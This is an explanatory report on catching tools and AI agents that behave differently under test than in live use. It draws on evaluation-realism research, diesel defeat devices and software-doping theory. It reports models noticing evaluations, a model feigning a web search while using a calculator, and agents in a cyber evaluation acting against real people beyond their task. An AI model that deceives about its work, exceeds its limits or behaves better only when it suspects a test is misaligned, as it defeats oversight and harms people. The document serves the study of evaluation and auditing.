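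The likelihood ratio in the model is the true one, but the provider has to act on an estimate. Burnat and Davidson's simulation shows how much this can matter. When the auditor published which 4 of the 12 rounds it would audit, one simulated company overstated its figure only in the other 8 and was never caught. The auditor caught companies using either of two substitute strategies in all 30 runs when it chose the rounds at random and kept the choice secret. A company that overstated every time lasted 1.3 rounds on average, while one that guessed the schedule lasted 2.1 and did about a third less unaudited misreporting. These companies followed fixed rules and didn't weigh costs against gains, and the auditor checked a third of all rounds, far more than the 1% in the booking example. The simulation supports keeping the choice of sessions secret, but it doesn't show how many tests an evaluator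 needs.

Another reason to announce the test share is that keeping it secret can weaken deterrence. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies people who game an algorithm's decisions, including cases where they can't observe the audit rate. They respond to the rate they believe in, so deterrence weakens if they underestimate it. A booking provider that believed only 0.05% of sessions were tests would add its fee even if test and live sessions were identical and the real share were 1%. The tests would eventually catch it, but only after customers had paid.

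Uncertainty about the *content* of tests helps the evaluator. Suppose the provider thinks there is a 10% chance that tests now include genuine flight histories as often as live sessions do, and a 90% chance that they never include them. Its estimate of the likelihood ratio is then 0.1, just low enough to deter it in the example. An evaluator who varies the tests and doesn't publish the details can therefore get some protection, because the provider only has to suspect that tests include a feature. This protection fails if the provider is sure of even one thing that tests lack. For example, if it knows that evaluators never complete a purchase, it can wait for the payment before acting.

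Finally, in the model, misconduct in live sessions carries no risk. If customers or their monitoring software notice a fraction $m$ of it, and the provider then loses $K$ as well, its average gain from a live session falls from $g$ to $g - mK$, which is zero or less once $m$ reaches $g/K$. With a penalty of 1,000 times the gain, noticing one case in 1,000 is enough, and this protects even the sessions that no test resembles. A company that compared every charge with the quoted fare would easily reach that rate for hidden fees, but the comparison would not reveal a copied passport number.

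## How close do current agent evaluations come, and what brings them closer?

Researchers measure how alike test and live sessions are by checking how often a classifier can tell them apart in a mixed set of unlabeled records. For AI agents, the classifier is usually a language model, known as a judge, that reads transcripts of what the agent wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. The judge may classify one transcript at a time as test or live, or it may try to pick out the test from a pair with one of each, where guessing is right half the time.

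### What a score near 50% establishes

A judge that does well shows that the sessions differ. A judge that does badly shows very little, since a better one might find something it missed. If a judge is right about a share $a$ of a large number of random pairs, elementary probability gives a lower limit on the total variation distance $d$ between the two sets:

$$d \ge 1 - \sqrt{2(1-a)}$$

If the judge is right 90% of the time, the distance is at least 0.55. At 50%, the lower limit is 0, and the formula never gives an upper limit. A judge that is reliably wrong also reveals a difference, because anyone could reverse its answers. Even a perfect judge would have scored only 52.5% in the frequent-flyer example, where 5% of live sessions had no protection.

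When a judge reads single transcripts, its tendency to label them as tests also affects the result. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that they were deployed, and the models still classified 15% to 55% of prompts as evaluations. A judge that labels everything a test gets half of a balanced set right without detecting any difference between tests and live sessions. The share of tests that a judge labels as tests therefore means little without the share of live sessions that it also labels as tests.

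### A rebuilt coding agent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran this kind of comparison on its own harness. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four AI models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the evaluator, plays the user, writes the instructions and makes up the result of every tool call for the model under test. Without enough guidance, the evaluator could define suspiciously convenient tools, return obviously fake results or behave unlike a real user.

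Souly and colleagues rebuilt the harness to resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They used a proxy to inspect the requests between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers, then copied the agent's tools, its pattern of requests and the way it manages its context. The evaluator model still simulated the tool results.

The live sessions came from AISI's own work with Claude Code, reconstructed from logged requests. A model summarised the task in each session, and the harness then ran those tasks as tests. This produced simulated versions of ordinary work to compare with the real sessions and the simulated sabotage scenarios. The judges saw pairs of transcripts in random order, with the question worded in one of eight ways.

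On ordinary tasks, the best judge, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, picked out the test 62% of the time, and most judges did worse than chance. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared sabotage scenarios from the rebuilt harness and the original Petri version, it called the original more test-like 74% of the time. But all the judges could still distinguish the rebuilt sabotage scenarios from live sessions, often because the scenarios were more sensitive and had higher stakes.

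The 62% is a good result, but it does not show that the test and live transcripts are indistinguishable. Taken at face value, it implies a distance of at least 0.13, and the judges had no labelled examples to learn from. The live transcripts all came from Sonnet 4.5, while each judge had produced the test transcripts it was judging, so differences in writing style could have raised or lowered the scores. According to the summary, all the models failed to distinguish the sessions reliably, but Souly and colleagues did not run this comparison on GPT-5, the fourth model.

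They found no confirmed sabotage, though they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when confident it wouldn't get caught. The models sometimes raised the possibility, unprompted, that they were being tested. The Opus preview did so in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%, respectively.

### The environment and the task

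According to Souly and colleagues, either the environment or the task can reveal an evaluation. The environment consists of the user's messages and the tools' results, which both depend on the harness. The task is what the user asks for. A better harness can make the environment realistic, but a scenario about sabotaging AI research will still look unusual because few models do such work in live use.

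It should be easier to keep a task from revealing that it is a test when a tool is being tested. A provider that adds hidden fees does so on ordinary bookings, so the evaluator can search for ordinary bookings and doesn't have to stage a crisis. The comparison on ordinary tasks, where the AISI harness did well, is therefore more relevant here.

Later work by some of the same researchers makes that result look less secure. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) report a "realism win rate", the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test as the more realistic session, with 50% as parity. They ran the model inside a coding agent's real harness instead of an imitation. On a set of coding scenarios, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.8.

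Those scenarios were mostly high-stakes, so Ahlqvist and colleagues also held the task fixed. They began each test with the first message of one of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared the result with the original session. Even with the best single method, the judges picked out the test more than 80% of the time for both Claude models. These judges were newer than AISI's, and each pair shared a task, which may have made small differences in the environment easier to spot. A likeness score applies only to the judges and sessions used to measure it, so evaluators need to measure it again when stronger judges become available.

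More computing power helps somewhat. In critique refinement, the evaluator drafts four versions of each action, revises each one twice using criticism from a copy of the model under test, and keeps the version that looks most like live use. This raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. It used roughly as much computing power as letting the evaluator take 235 turns instead of 30. The tests also strayed further from the intended scenario. For GPT-5.5, the score for staying on it fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

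### Measuring what the tool receives

The judges in all these studies were models reading transcripts. A transcript normally omits the network address, the access token, the client's fingerprint and the age of the account. In a Petri test, no request reaches a provider. A harness could hold these judges to 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, and still send a test token with every real request.

A measurement from the tool's side would need different records and a different score:

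1. **Record the requests.** The company logs everything that the provider would receive, in the same way for test and live sessions. AISI's proxy did something similar for one provider, since it captured what Claude Code sends to Anthropic.
2. **Add what happens later.** Payments, cancellations and refunds belong in the record, because a provider can use them to work out which past sessions were tests.
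3. **Keep accounts together.** If sessions from one account appear in both the training data and the data for scoring, the classifier can succeed by memorising the account.
4. **Train the classifier on labelled sessions.** A provider that has ever received a test token has labels of its own, so a judge without any would underestimate it.
5. **Score it one-sidedly.** The useful figure is the share of live sessions that the classifier can pick out while mistaking almost no tests for live use. Overall accuracy hides it.

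The last step takes many tests. If a feature never appears in $n$ independent tests, its true frequency in tests could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. With 50 tests, that limit is 6%, so an evaluator could not tell whether a feature found in 5% of live sessions was rarer in tests. With 600 tests, the limit is 0.5%, a tenth of the live rate.

An outside auditor can't make this comparison unless a customer shares its live logs. Even a company with good logs can't see what the provider knows from other sources, such as how the provider's other customers behave.

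### Replaying live tasks

The closest match between test and live transcripts comes from reusing live sessions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write another. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.38% of the real conversations and 5.12% of the simulated ones as evaluations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the sessions in every group of traditional tests as evaluations, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

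Similar rates are expected, because everything in a simulated conversation except the last reply is real. But similar rates don't guarantee similar behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 turns, while the real rate was 35.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. A judge that relies on exam questions to recognise a test could easily overlook such differences.

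Tools make replay harder because their results depend on a world that has since changed. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools in 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge comparing a real ending with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% once the imitator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. The team had also improved the imitator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, which makes the result more convincing.

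To test a real booking service, the evaluator would have to resend it the old tasks, perhaps with the travel dates moved forward, and this creates a privacy problem. OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve its models, and removed identifying details first. In a booking, those details include the name, the card and the frequent-flyer number, and replacing them with invented ones brings back the signs of a test that replay was supposed to remove. Using the real details of travellers who agree to it would solve this, but those travellers may not be typical customers.

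According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), replay also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Outside auditors have no production data to replay, though public conversations are a partial substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data.

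Other researchers add a test to the end of a real session. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe one such method, LURE, which replays an agent's real work and then appends an evaluation prompt. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a useful way to measure how much the added part reveals that the session is a test. A judge compares both the original session and its continuation with other real sessions, and any drop in the win rate is attributed to the continuation. A third of the 30 comparison sessions contain misbehaviour, so misbehaviour alone doesn't reveal a test. A comparison set for bookings should also include some that went wrong.

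### Live interfaces, varied harnesses and unannounced checks

Aonzo and colleagues recommend first listing what the subject of a test can observe and what it would gain by acting on those observations. They wrote this for agents, but it works for tools too. They also treat probing of the environment as a sign of risk. For example, a package that formats text has no obvious reason to list the other programs running on a computer. Probing is a much weaker sign on websites, because many legitimate sites fingerprint visitors to keep out bots.

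Aonzo and colleagues would also compare records from the standard test with records from their shadow executions, which hold back only irreversible actions. If a booking tool quotes different prices in the two, the evaluator can investigate the difference before buying any tickets.

Since a fee may appear only at payment, some tests have to include a completed purchase. Suppose that 30% of live sessions end in a purchase and that, as in the earlier example, a feature must appear in tests at least a tenth as often as in live use. Then at least 3% of tests should end in a purchase. For 10,000 tests a year, that means buying at least 300 tickets, which would cost €45,000 at €150 each. Refundable fares would recover much of the money, but cancelling every ticket would let the tool identify the tests.

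Aonzo and colleagues also advise running the same tasks with different tool wrappers, logging modes and delays, and reporting the worst result. This can expose a tool that reacts to one harness, but it doesn't help if every variant reveals the test in the same way, for example by using the same test token.

The worst of many results can also look bad by chance alone. If an honest tool fails 5% of bookings at random, and an evaluator tries ten variants with 20 bookings each, there is about a 54% chance that at least one variant fails three or more bookings, a rate of 15% or higher. The evaluator should repeat the worst variant with new bookings before blaming the provider.

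Their last recommendation is to repeat audits unpredictably after deployment. The company could choose live bookings at random and, once they are complete, compare the quote, the charge and the ticket. Because these bookings are real, nothing marks them as tests for the provider to recognise beforehand. However, by the time of the check, a real customer has already paid any hidden fee. The company could instead make its own purchases through the live service, using the same accounts and machines as customers' bookings. This spares the customers, but the evaluator again has to make the traveller and the trip look real.

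| Method | Privacy | Money | Real side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying live tasks | Testers handle customers' past sessions | A system to build once, then computing time | None with imitated tools; real requests and perhaps purchases with real ones |
| Live interfaces with the last step held back | Little, if staff use their own details | A safeguard for each irreversible action | Extra load on the provider, and possibly seats held for nobody |
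| Varying the harness | Little beyond the original test | Each variant repeats the test | Those of the original test, multiplied |
| Checking live bookings at random | Reviewers see customers' trips and payments | Staff time | None added by the check, but customers bear any misconduct |
| Own purchases inside the live service | Staff or volunteers give real details | Fares and cancellation charges | Real tickets, charges and records |

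### Containment and realism

The more realistic a test is, the more damage an agent can do in it. AISI gave agents open internet access in a cyber evaluation because a capable human attacker would have it. AISI reported that the exercise covered seven models and 122 runs. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the agents took sustained action against real people, which went beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work.

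OpenAI has moved further towards containment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes keeping models in sandboxed environments during research, with no live internet access in frontier training. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models use a stored version of the web instead. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* applies the containment to evaluation as well as training, and acknowledges that these research settings differ from those customers use.

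A saved copy of the web is safer than the live web, but easier to recognise as a test. A saved booking page can't show today's fare or issue a ticket, and an agent may notice. Cutting the connection also doesn't hide who is running the test. AISI blocked an agent called OpenClaw from the outside network, except for access to language models, and told it to find out how and why it had been deployed. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the research. A dishonest software package installed on the same machine might have found much of this too.

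Isolation also leaves the real tool untested. Containment guards against the agent, but an evaluator auditing a booking service doesn't need a dangerous or unreleased agent. The evaluator can use the agent that customers already use, with a spending limit and access only to that provider. If the company enforces these limits through a proxy, it should send live traffic through the same proxy. Otherwise, the provider could identify every test by the proxy's network address.

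This doesn't fully solve the problem for a new agent. Until the company trusts the new agent with live services, it can only use the old one to audit the provider, and the two agents may click, type and time their requests differently. A provider could treat the old agent honestly and the new one badly, so the company has to repeat the audit when the new agent goes live.

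## How were the car makers' defeat devices found?

An evaluator who buys real tickets through a live booking service is using a small-scale version of the method that exposed Volkswagen. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, put portable instruments in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, all diesels, and drove them on city streets, motorways and hills in California. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the American standard allowed, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the standard.

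Both Volkswagens had passed the official test on rollers at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, so a broken part was unlikely to explain their high emissions on the road. The BMW showed that a diesel could stay clean on such roads. But the researchers could not tell why the Volkswagens' emissions rose, and they accused nobody of cheating when they published their results in May 2014.

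Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall to fix the cars. According to the EPA's later notice of violation, CARB retested cars in the laboratory and on the road and found that the recall had helped only a little. CARB then broadened its tests to look for the cause, and none of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results. The EPA and CARB made clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the results better.

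Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained defeat devices, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The EPA's notice of 18 September covered about 482,000 cars. A week later the agency announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its routine checks. Its second notice, in November, covered 3.0-litre cars from 2014 to 2016. Volkswagen then told the EPA that all its American 3.0-litre diesels since 2009 had a defeat device.

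The recall may have made the software harder to catch. Bernard, German and colleagues (2019) write in *Catching Defeat Devices* that Volkswagen added its steering-wheel check while it was proposing fixes to the American regulators. The company had approved the check in 2013, so it may have used the repairs to install it in more cars. An evaluator who reports a fault to a tool's provider should therefore retest the repaired tool under new conditions as well as the old ones.

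Certification tests had missed the software since the cars went on sale in 2008 because the cars did meet the standard on the rollers. Repeating the official test on a car from a dealer would have produced another pass. The university's researchers succeeded by driving the cars on the road, which meant giving up the repeatability that certification needs. Traffic and weather made each trip slightly different, but these differences were far too small to explain an excess of 15 times the standard.

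### What each method finds and misses

Measuring a car's emissions on the road with portable equipment gives direct evidence of a gap between its test and road emissions. European governments used this method widely after 2015. Bernard and colleagues report that in those governments' tests, 67 cars approved under Euro 6, the newest European standard at the time, averaged 4.5 times the NOx limit. One in ten stayed within the limit, and 13% emitted more than ten times the limit.

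Measuring a car's emissions on the road doesn't show what caused them, and the measuring equipment can itself reveal to the car that it is being tested. The equipment may hang from the tow hook, hold the boot open, change the pressure in the exhaust or occupy the car's diagnostic socket. Bernard and colleagues recommend using small sensors that work independently of the car's computer, or doing a comparison run without the more intrusive equipment to see whether emissions change.

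The EU has since added a road test, called Real Driving Emissions (RDE), to vehicle approval. It sets limits on temperature and altitude and requires city driving first, then country roads, then motorway. Software could in principle recognise that sequence too. The EPA and CARB have also started testing cars on the road, but they keep the exact method secret so that manufacturers can't prepare for it.

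Altered laboratory tests keep the car on rollers but change another condition. In 2017 the magazine Der Spiegel and the testing organisation TÜV Nord investigated an accusation that Audi and Porsche cars responded to being tilted. They put a piece of wood under the wheels that stand still during the test, and the car exceeded the NOx limit by 68%. Such a result is easy to interpret because a slight slope should hardly affect an engine on rollers, but it is difficult to work out which condition to change.

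After the scandal, Britain, France and Germany each ran a programme of altered tests. Britain used seven kinds of test, France three and Germany eight. Among the three programmes, testers started the official cycle with a warm engine, changed its speed profile slightly and drove it on a road or track. According to ICCT's *Defeat device testing in the EU*, these programmes are useful only for screening. The British testers concentrated on devices that worked like Volkswagen's, so they could have missed one that sensed the climate control or the rear wheels. Nearly all the road tests in the three countries took place in winter, so if a car polluted more on the road, the testers couldn't tell whether it was reacting to the cold or to some other sign of real driving.

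Remote sensing measures the exhaust of passing cars from the roadside. The drivers are ordinary owners on ordinary trips, so there is no staged test for a defeat device to detect. ICCT's *“Suspicious” emission levels were found in at least 77% of tests* (2023) describes an analysis of 700,000 such measurements from five European countries. About 75% of diesel engine families had average emissions above the ICCT's "extreme" threshold, at which it considers a prohibited device almost certain.

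Each reading lasts only a moment and may catch a cold engine or a hard acceleration, so averages are more informative than readings from single cars. Even an average can't identify the trigger. A fault shared by a whole family of vehicles could also produce extreme figures, though the ICCT thinks this is exceedingly rare. The ICCT applies "almost certain" to any control strategy that the EU's highest court might now prohibit, so the 75% is not an estimate of how many engines recognised a test as Volkswagen's did.

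Firmware analysis looks for defeat devices in the software itself. Contag and colleagues wrote a program called CurveDiff that searches copies of control-unit firmware, known as images, for Volkswagen's time and distance curves. It found 406 potential defeat devices in 926 images, from eight years and more than a dozen models. Testing so many versions on the road would have been impractical. But CurveDiff finds only one known design, and would miss a timer like Fiat's, which doesn't use these curves. Bernard and colleagues point out that even Felix Domke, who found the relevant code in Volkswagen's software, knew beforehand that it compared distance with time. Reading the code also doesn't establish how much more the car pollutes.

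Since September 2020, EU approval authorities have had the right to access vehicle software. According to the European Commission's *Manipulating vehicle emissions* (2023), since 2016 manufacturers have also had to declare to these authorities any change to the emission controls that may occur outside the conditions of the road test. An authority can then question such a change before the car goes on sale, without having to discover it first.

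The Commission adds that it has found no evidence of a defeat device since 2020. That is encouraging, but Volkswagen's device went unproven for about seven years. The road test and the duty to declare also arrived at around the same time, so it is hard to credit either one alone. A dishonest manufacturer can leave things out of its declaration, as Volkswagen did under similar American rules. The main value of a declaration may be that a manufacturer will struggle to defend a change in behaviour that it had a duty to declare and didn't. A company could similarly require a booking provider to list every condition under which prices or fees change.

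### Seven steps on two Mercedes cars

Bernard and colleagues combined several of these methods into a protocol and tried it on two diesel Mercedes C-Class cars from 2015, a C180 and a C200. It has seven steps:

1. Choose a suspicious car. Covering 90% of the EU's 2016 car sales would have meant testing 1,500 model variants, or about 100 after grouping similar ones, so it makes sense to start from roadside data and other people's tests. Earlier results for the C-Class ranged from below the limit to more than 7.5 times it.
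2. Confirm the gap. The road test comes first, in case the laboratory test triggers something that affects later driving. On the road the C180 averaged 8.3 times the limit and the C200 6.5 times. In the laboratory both passed with about 15% to spare.
3. Add instruments. Measuring NOx both as it leaves the engine and at the tailpipe reveals whether the engine is making more of it or the exhaust system is removing less.
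4. Test on the road, moving step by step towards laboratory conditions.
5. Test in the laboratory, moving step by step towards road conditions.
6. Compare the results with what engineers know about the parts. For example, the efficiency of a catalyst that uses urea depends strongly on its temperature, so the two should change together.
7. Ask the manufacturer to explain. Only an authority can insist on answers, so the ICCT did not take this step.

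In the fourth step, the C200 drove the same route four times within the EU's rules for road tests. It emitted 2.6 times the limit on its cleanest run and 7.3 times the limit on its dirtiest. Bernard and colleagues linked this spread to air temperature, because the car seemed to recirculate less exhaust below about 12 °C.

They also drove the C200 around the same track 14 times. The car used more urea from the third lap, as the engine began to produce more NOx. From the tenth lap it used less urea, although the driving and the engine's NOx stayed about the same. Since nothing outside the car had changed much, the likely trigger was something that accumulates, such as running time or the amount of urea already used.

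ICCT's *A Step-by-Step Methodology for Vehicle Testing to Catch Defeat Devices* gives the results in order of severity:

| Car | Test | Air temperature | NOx as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C200 | Official cycle in the laboratory, cold engine | 23 °C | 0.85 |
| C200 | Official cycle in the laboratory, hot engine | 23 °C | 2.6 |
| C200 | Official cycle on a track, hot engine | 16 °C | 3.3 |
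| C200 | Road test within EU rules, average of four | 9–15 °C | 4.7 |
| C200 | Road test within EU rules, average of two | 7–10 °C | 6.4 |
| C180 | Ordinary driving | 2–7 °C | 8.3 |
| C180 | A different city cycle in the laboratory | 23 °C | 9.9 |
| C180 | The same city cycle | 12 °C | 16 |
| C180 | The same city cycle | 0 °C | 20 |

Starting with a hot engine tripled the C200's emissions on the official cycle. Moving that cycle from the rollers to a track added much less, even though the air was colder, so the C200 probably did not depend on detecting the rollers. Comparing only the first and last rows would have shown a larger gap but almost nothing about its cause.

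Faults in the car can confuse such an investigation. Partway through, the C200 signalled abnormal AdBlue flow, and a dealer repaired the car. Bernard and colleagues then repeated the official test to check that it still passed before continuing.

They concluded that the cars probably contained several defeat devices, but they could not confirm this without the software or an explanation from Mercedes. Their conclusion has some support from findings on the Mercedes Vito van, which has a similar 1.6-litre engine. In 2018 Germany's vehicle regulator, the KBA, identified five devices in the van that it considered illegal. Mercedes denied any wrongdoing.

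### From a gap to a switch

A car may pollute more on the road than in the laboratory without having a defeat device. Its engine may be working harder, or its exhaust cooler may be too small for motorway speeds, which would raise emissions there even if the software always ran the same way. The ICCT argues that to prove a defeat device under the EU's definition, an investigator has to show how the car sensed normal driving and how the emission controls changed as a result.

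The direction of a change can help distinguish the two explanations. Catalysts clean exhaust better when hot, so a diesel restarted with a warm engine should emit less NOx than one started cold. In American tests, emissions after a hot restart averaged only 15% of those after a cold start. Most European diesels emitted more NOx after a hot restart, and Bernard and colleagues consider a defeat device the only possible explanation. British officials accepted the manufacturers' explanation that warm engines produce more NOx. Checking it would have required measuring the exhaust recirculation, the temperatures, and the NOx before and after the catalyst, following both hot and cold starts.

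Another useful check is to return the car to test conditions after it has left them. If emissions fall at once, the increase may have had a physical cause. If they stay high until something resets the car, its software must be storing a record of the trip, which Bernard and colleagues treat as a clear sign of a defeat device. Volkswagen's cars would have shown this sign, because once a trip had left every stored band, the car could not return to test mode on that trip.

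An evaluator could try the same on a booking tool that adds fees to an account after a real purchase, by returning to the original kind of request from the same account and checking whether the fees disappear. If they persist, the provider is probably keeping a record of the account, and tests on new accounts will never show the problem.

### The engine-protection exemption

Even a proven switch could be lawful in Europe, because EU law, like American law, allows a car to reduce its emission controls when necessary to protect the engine from damage and keep the vehicle safe. Manufacturers relied heavily on this exemption to defend controls that weakened in cool weather. They said recirculating exhaust in cold air causes condensation, which can harm the engine. The controls began to weaken when the temperature fell below a threshold between 10 and 17 °C, depending on the manufacturer, and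 temperatures in Europe are below that for a large part of the year.

Condensation poses some risk, but the risk depends on the temperature inside the engine's intake, which a warm engine can keep high even on a cold day. Bernard and colleagues therefore argue that the software should estimate the intake temperature and reduce recirculation only when necessary. Several cars met the limits in cold weather, so the problem could be solved.

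American regulators had ruled out much of this defence by publishing guidance that rejects reductions needed only because the manufacturer chose inferior parts. The EU published no guidance on identifying illegal devices until 2017. Its national authorities had little expertise and usually accepted what manufacturers told them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the exemption in December 2020, ruling that only "immediate risks of damage which create a specific hazard" during driving can justify a defeat device. In July 2022 it added that nothing can justify a device that operates for most of the year in normal driving. Some of the manufacturers' explanations therefore became evidence against them. The ICCT reviewed statements that manufacturers had made to four national authorities and identified 66 models with strategies that it considers prohibited under the rulings. In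 48 of them, the emissions controls weakened at low temperatures typical in the EU.

### The English diesel trial

An English court has since read the same law very differently. About 1.6 million owners are suing manufacturers over diesels from roughly 2012 to 2018, and a trial of the main legal questions began in October 2025. It examined 20 sample vehicles made by Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën. The judge's ruling of 10 July, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Cockerill, 2026), records that the owners alleged about 40 defeat devices. They said around seven of these recognised the test cycle, though none was the same as Volkswagen's.

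The dispute was over how to read a definition almost identical to the American one, which describes a defeat device as one that senses something "for the purpose of" adjusting the emission controls and makes them less effective in normal use. The owners' reading would make a car illegal if it recirculated a fraction of a percent less exhaust for a moment at −10 °C. Cockerill thought that practically every diesel of the period would then be illegal. Some manufacturers took a nearly as extreme position in the opposite direction, claiming wide freedom to balance NOx against other aims as long as the car passed its test.

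Cockerill decided that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test, or the boundary of its conditions, and that its purpose must be to make the controls work better during the test. In the terms of Ferrara's definition, the owners had to prove a discriminator as well as a gap between how the controls worked in the test and on the road. The American regulation has similar wording but has long covered devices that never recognise a test.

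Most of the allegations failed under this reading, but two devices met it. Constable (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, a later ruling by another judge in the same litigation, summarises how they worked:

- A Mercedes device affected how the car cooled its engine. It operated when the air temperature, oil temperature and air pressure matched the official test, and a timer ended it slightly after the test would have finished. Mercedes removed it with a software update in December 2015.
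- A Peugeot-Citroën device split the main injection of fuel in two when seven conditions were met, all of which coincided with the most demanding part of the official cycle. In a road test it operated for one second.

The second device was mainly meant to reduce noise and soot, but Cockerill still found that its design gave the greatest benefit in the test. She said that the Mercedes device did not reduce the effectiveness of the emission controls, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). On her reading, a device can apparently be unlawful even without proof that it makes those controls less effective.

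She also set out what she would have decided under a broader definition. By Constable's count, 12 of 32 alleged devices from four of the manufacturers would then have been unlawful. The owners' lawyers calculated that these were in 12 of the 20 sample cars. Most of the allegations would therefore still have failed, although most of the cars would have contained an unlawful device. For this purpose, Cockerill took normal driving to mean air temperatures from 3 to 30 °C, which includes the 12 °C at which the ICCT's C200 seemed to change its behaviour.

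Leigh Day (2026), a law firm that represents many of the owners, says that Cockerill declined to follow several key rulings of the EU court, which no longer bind English judges after Brexit. The two courts differ mainly in how they define a defeat device. Their tests for the exemption are much alike, according to the High Court's official summary of the ruling, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). The manufacturer must prove that any risk to the engine is immediate and creates a specific hazard. But a manufacturer needs the exemption only if its device meets the definition, and few devices now do in England.

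According to the same summary, analysis on paper will usually be insufficient to prove that a device made the controls less effective, and even with test data, none of the experts' ways of isolating one setting's effect on NOx was entirely satisfactory. The parties in that trial had the original software and could reinstall it in sample cars and test them on the road and in the laboratory. A customer of a booking service has none of that access, so a contract that forbids only "detecting tests" would leave the customer to prove the hardest part of the case. A contract that forbids any undeclared change in prices or behaviour, whatever triggers it, would be easier to enforce.

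The English position may still change. Cockerill refused the owners permission to appeal on 8 October 2026 (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). They can still apply directly to the Court of Appeal, and their lawyers intend to. Constable had postponed the trial on damages for every manufacturer except Mercedes. Mercedes has told the court that the owners suffered no loss (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*).

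## Can varied tests expose a hidden switch without the code?

The experts in the English diesel trial could reinstall a car's original software and test it. A company that buys flights through somebody else's server can only send requests and examine the responses, which computer scientists call black-box testing. Much of the theory of using black-box tests against dishonest software comes from a small group of researchers whose work began with the diesel scandal.

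### Software doping and robust cleanness

In *Facets of Software Doping* (2016), Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues call software "doped" if its manufacturer has hidden a function in it that deliberately favours some party against the interest of the user or society. Their simplest example is a printer that refuses another company's ink cartridge even though the cartridge would work. Because intent is hard to establish, they leave it out of their more precise definitions. Under one of these, a printer is clean if it prints the same document in the same way with every compatible cartridge.

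A definition like that would clear Volkswagen, because the only standard inputs for a car are those of the official test, and Volkswagen's diesels behaved well on them. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore also consider inputs near the standard ones. They assume a contract that specifies the standard inputs, a way to measure the distance $d_{\text{in}}$ between two inputs and the distance $d_{\text{out}}$ between two outputs, and a tolerance for each, $\kappa_i$ and $\kappa_o$. A program $P$ is *robustly clean* if, for every standard input $i$ and every other input $i'$,

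$$d_{\text{in}}(i,i') \le \kappa_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad d_{\text{out}}\big(P(i),P(i')\big) \le \kappa_o.$$

The contract requires an input close to a standard one to give an output close to the standard output. It doesn't cover inputs further away, where a product may have good reasons to behave differently. For example, a battery might block an unusually high current for safety.

Barthe and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy emission controller that sets the urea dose based on the throttle position. In D'Argenio and colleagues' version, the throttle goes up to 2 but the official test only goes up to 1, and NOx equals throttle³ / (2 × dose). The undoped controller always injects a dose of throttle², so NOx is throttle / 2. The doped controller does the same within the test range, but above that range, it injects a dose equal to the throttle value, so NOx is throttle² / 2.

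| Throttle | NOx, honest controller | NOx, doped controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (top of the official test) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

With tolerances of 2 for the throttle and 1 for NOx, the honest controller is robustly clean because its NOx never varies by more than 1. The doped controller is not, because its NOx rises by 1.5 between throttle 1 and throttle 2.

The result depends heavily on the tolerances. If the throttle tolerance were only 0.2, a tester could go no higher than 1.2, where the doped controller emits 0.22 more NOx than at the test's highest throttle setting, so it would count as clean. D'Argenio and colleagues also offer a more flexible definition, in which the output tolerance depends on how far the input has moved. A rule that allowed NOx to rise by half the change in throttle plus 0.05 would pass the honest controller everywhere and catch the doped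 one at 1.2.

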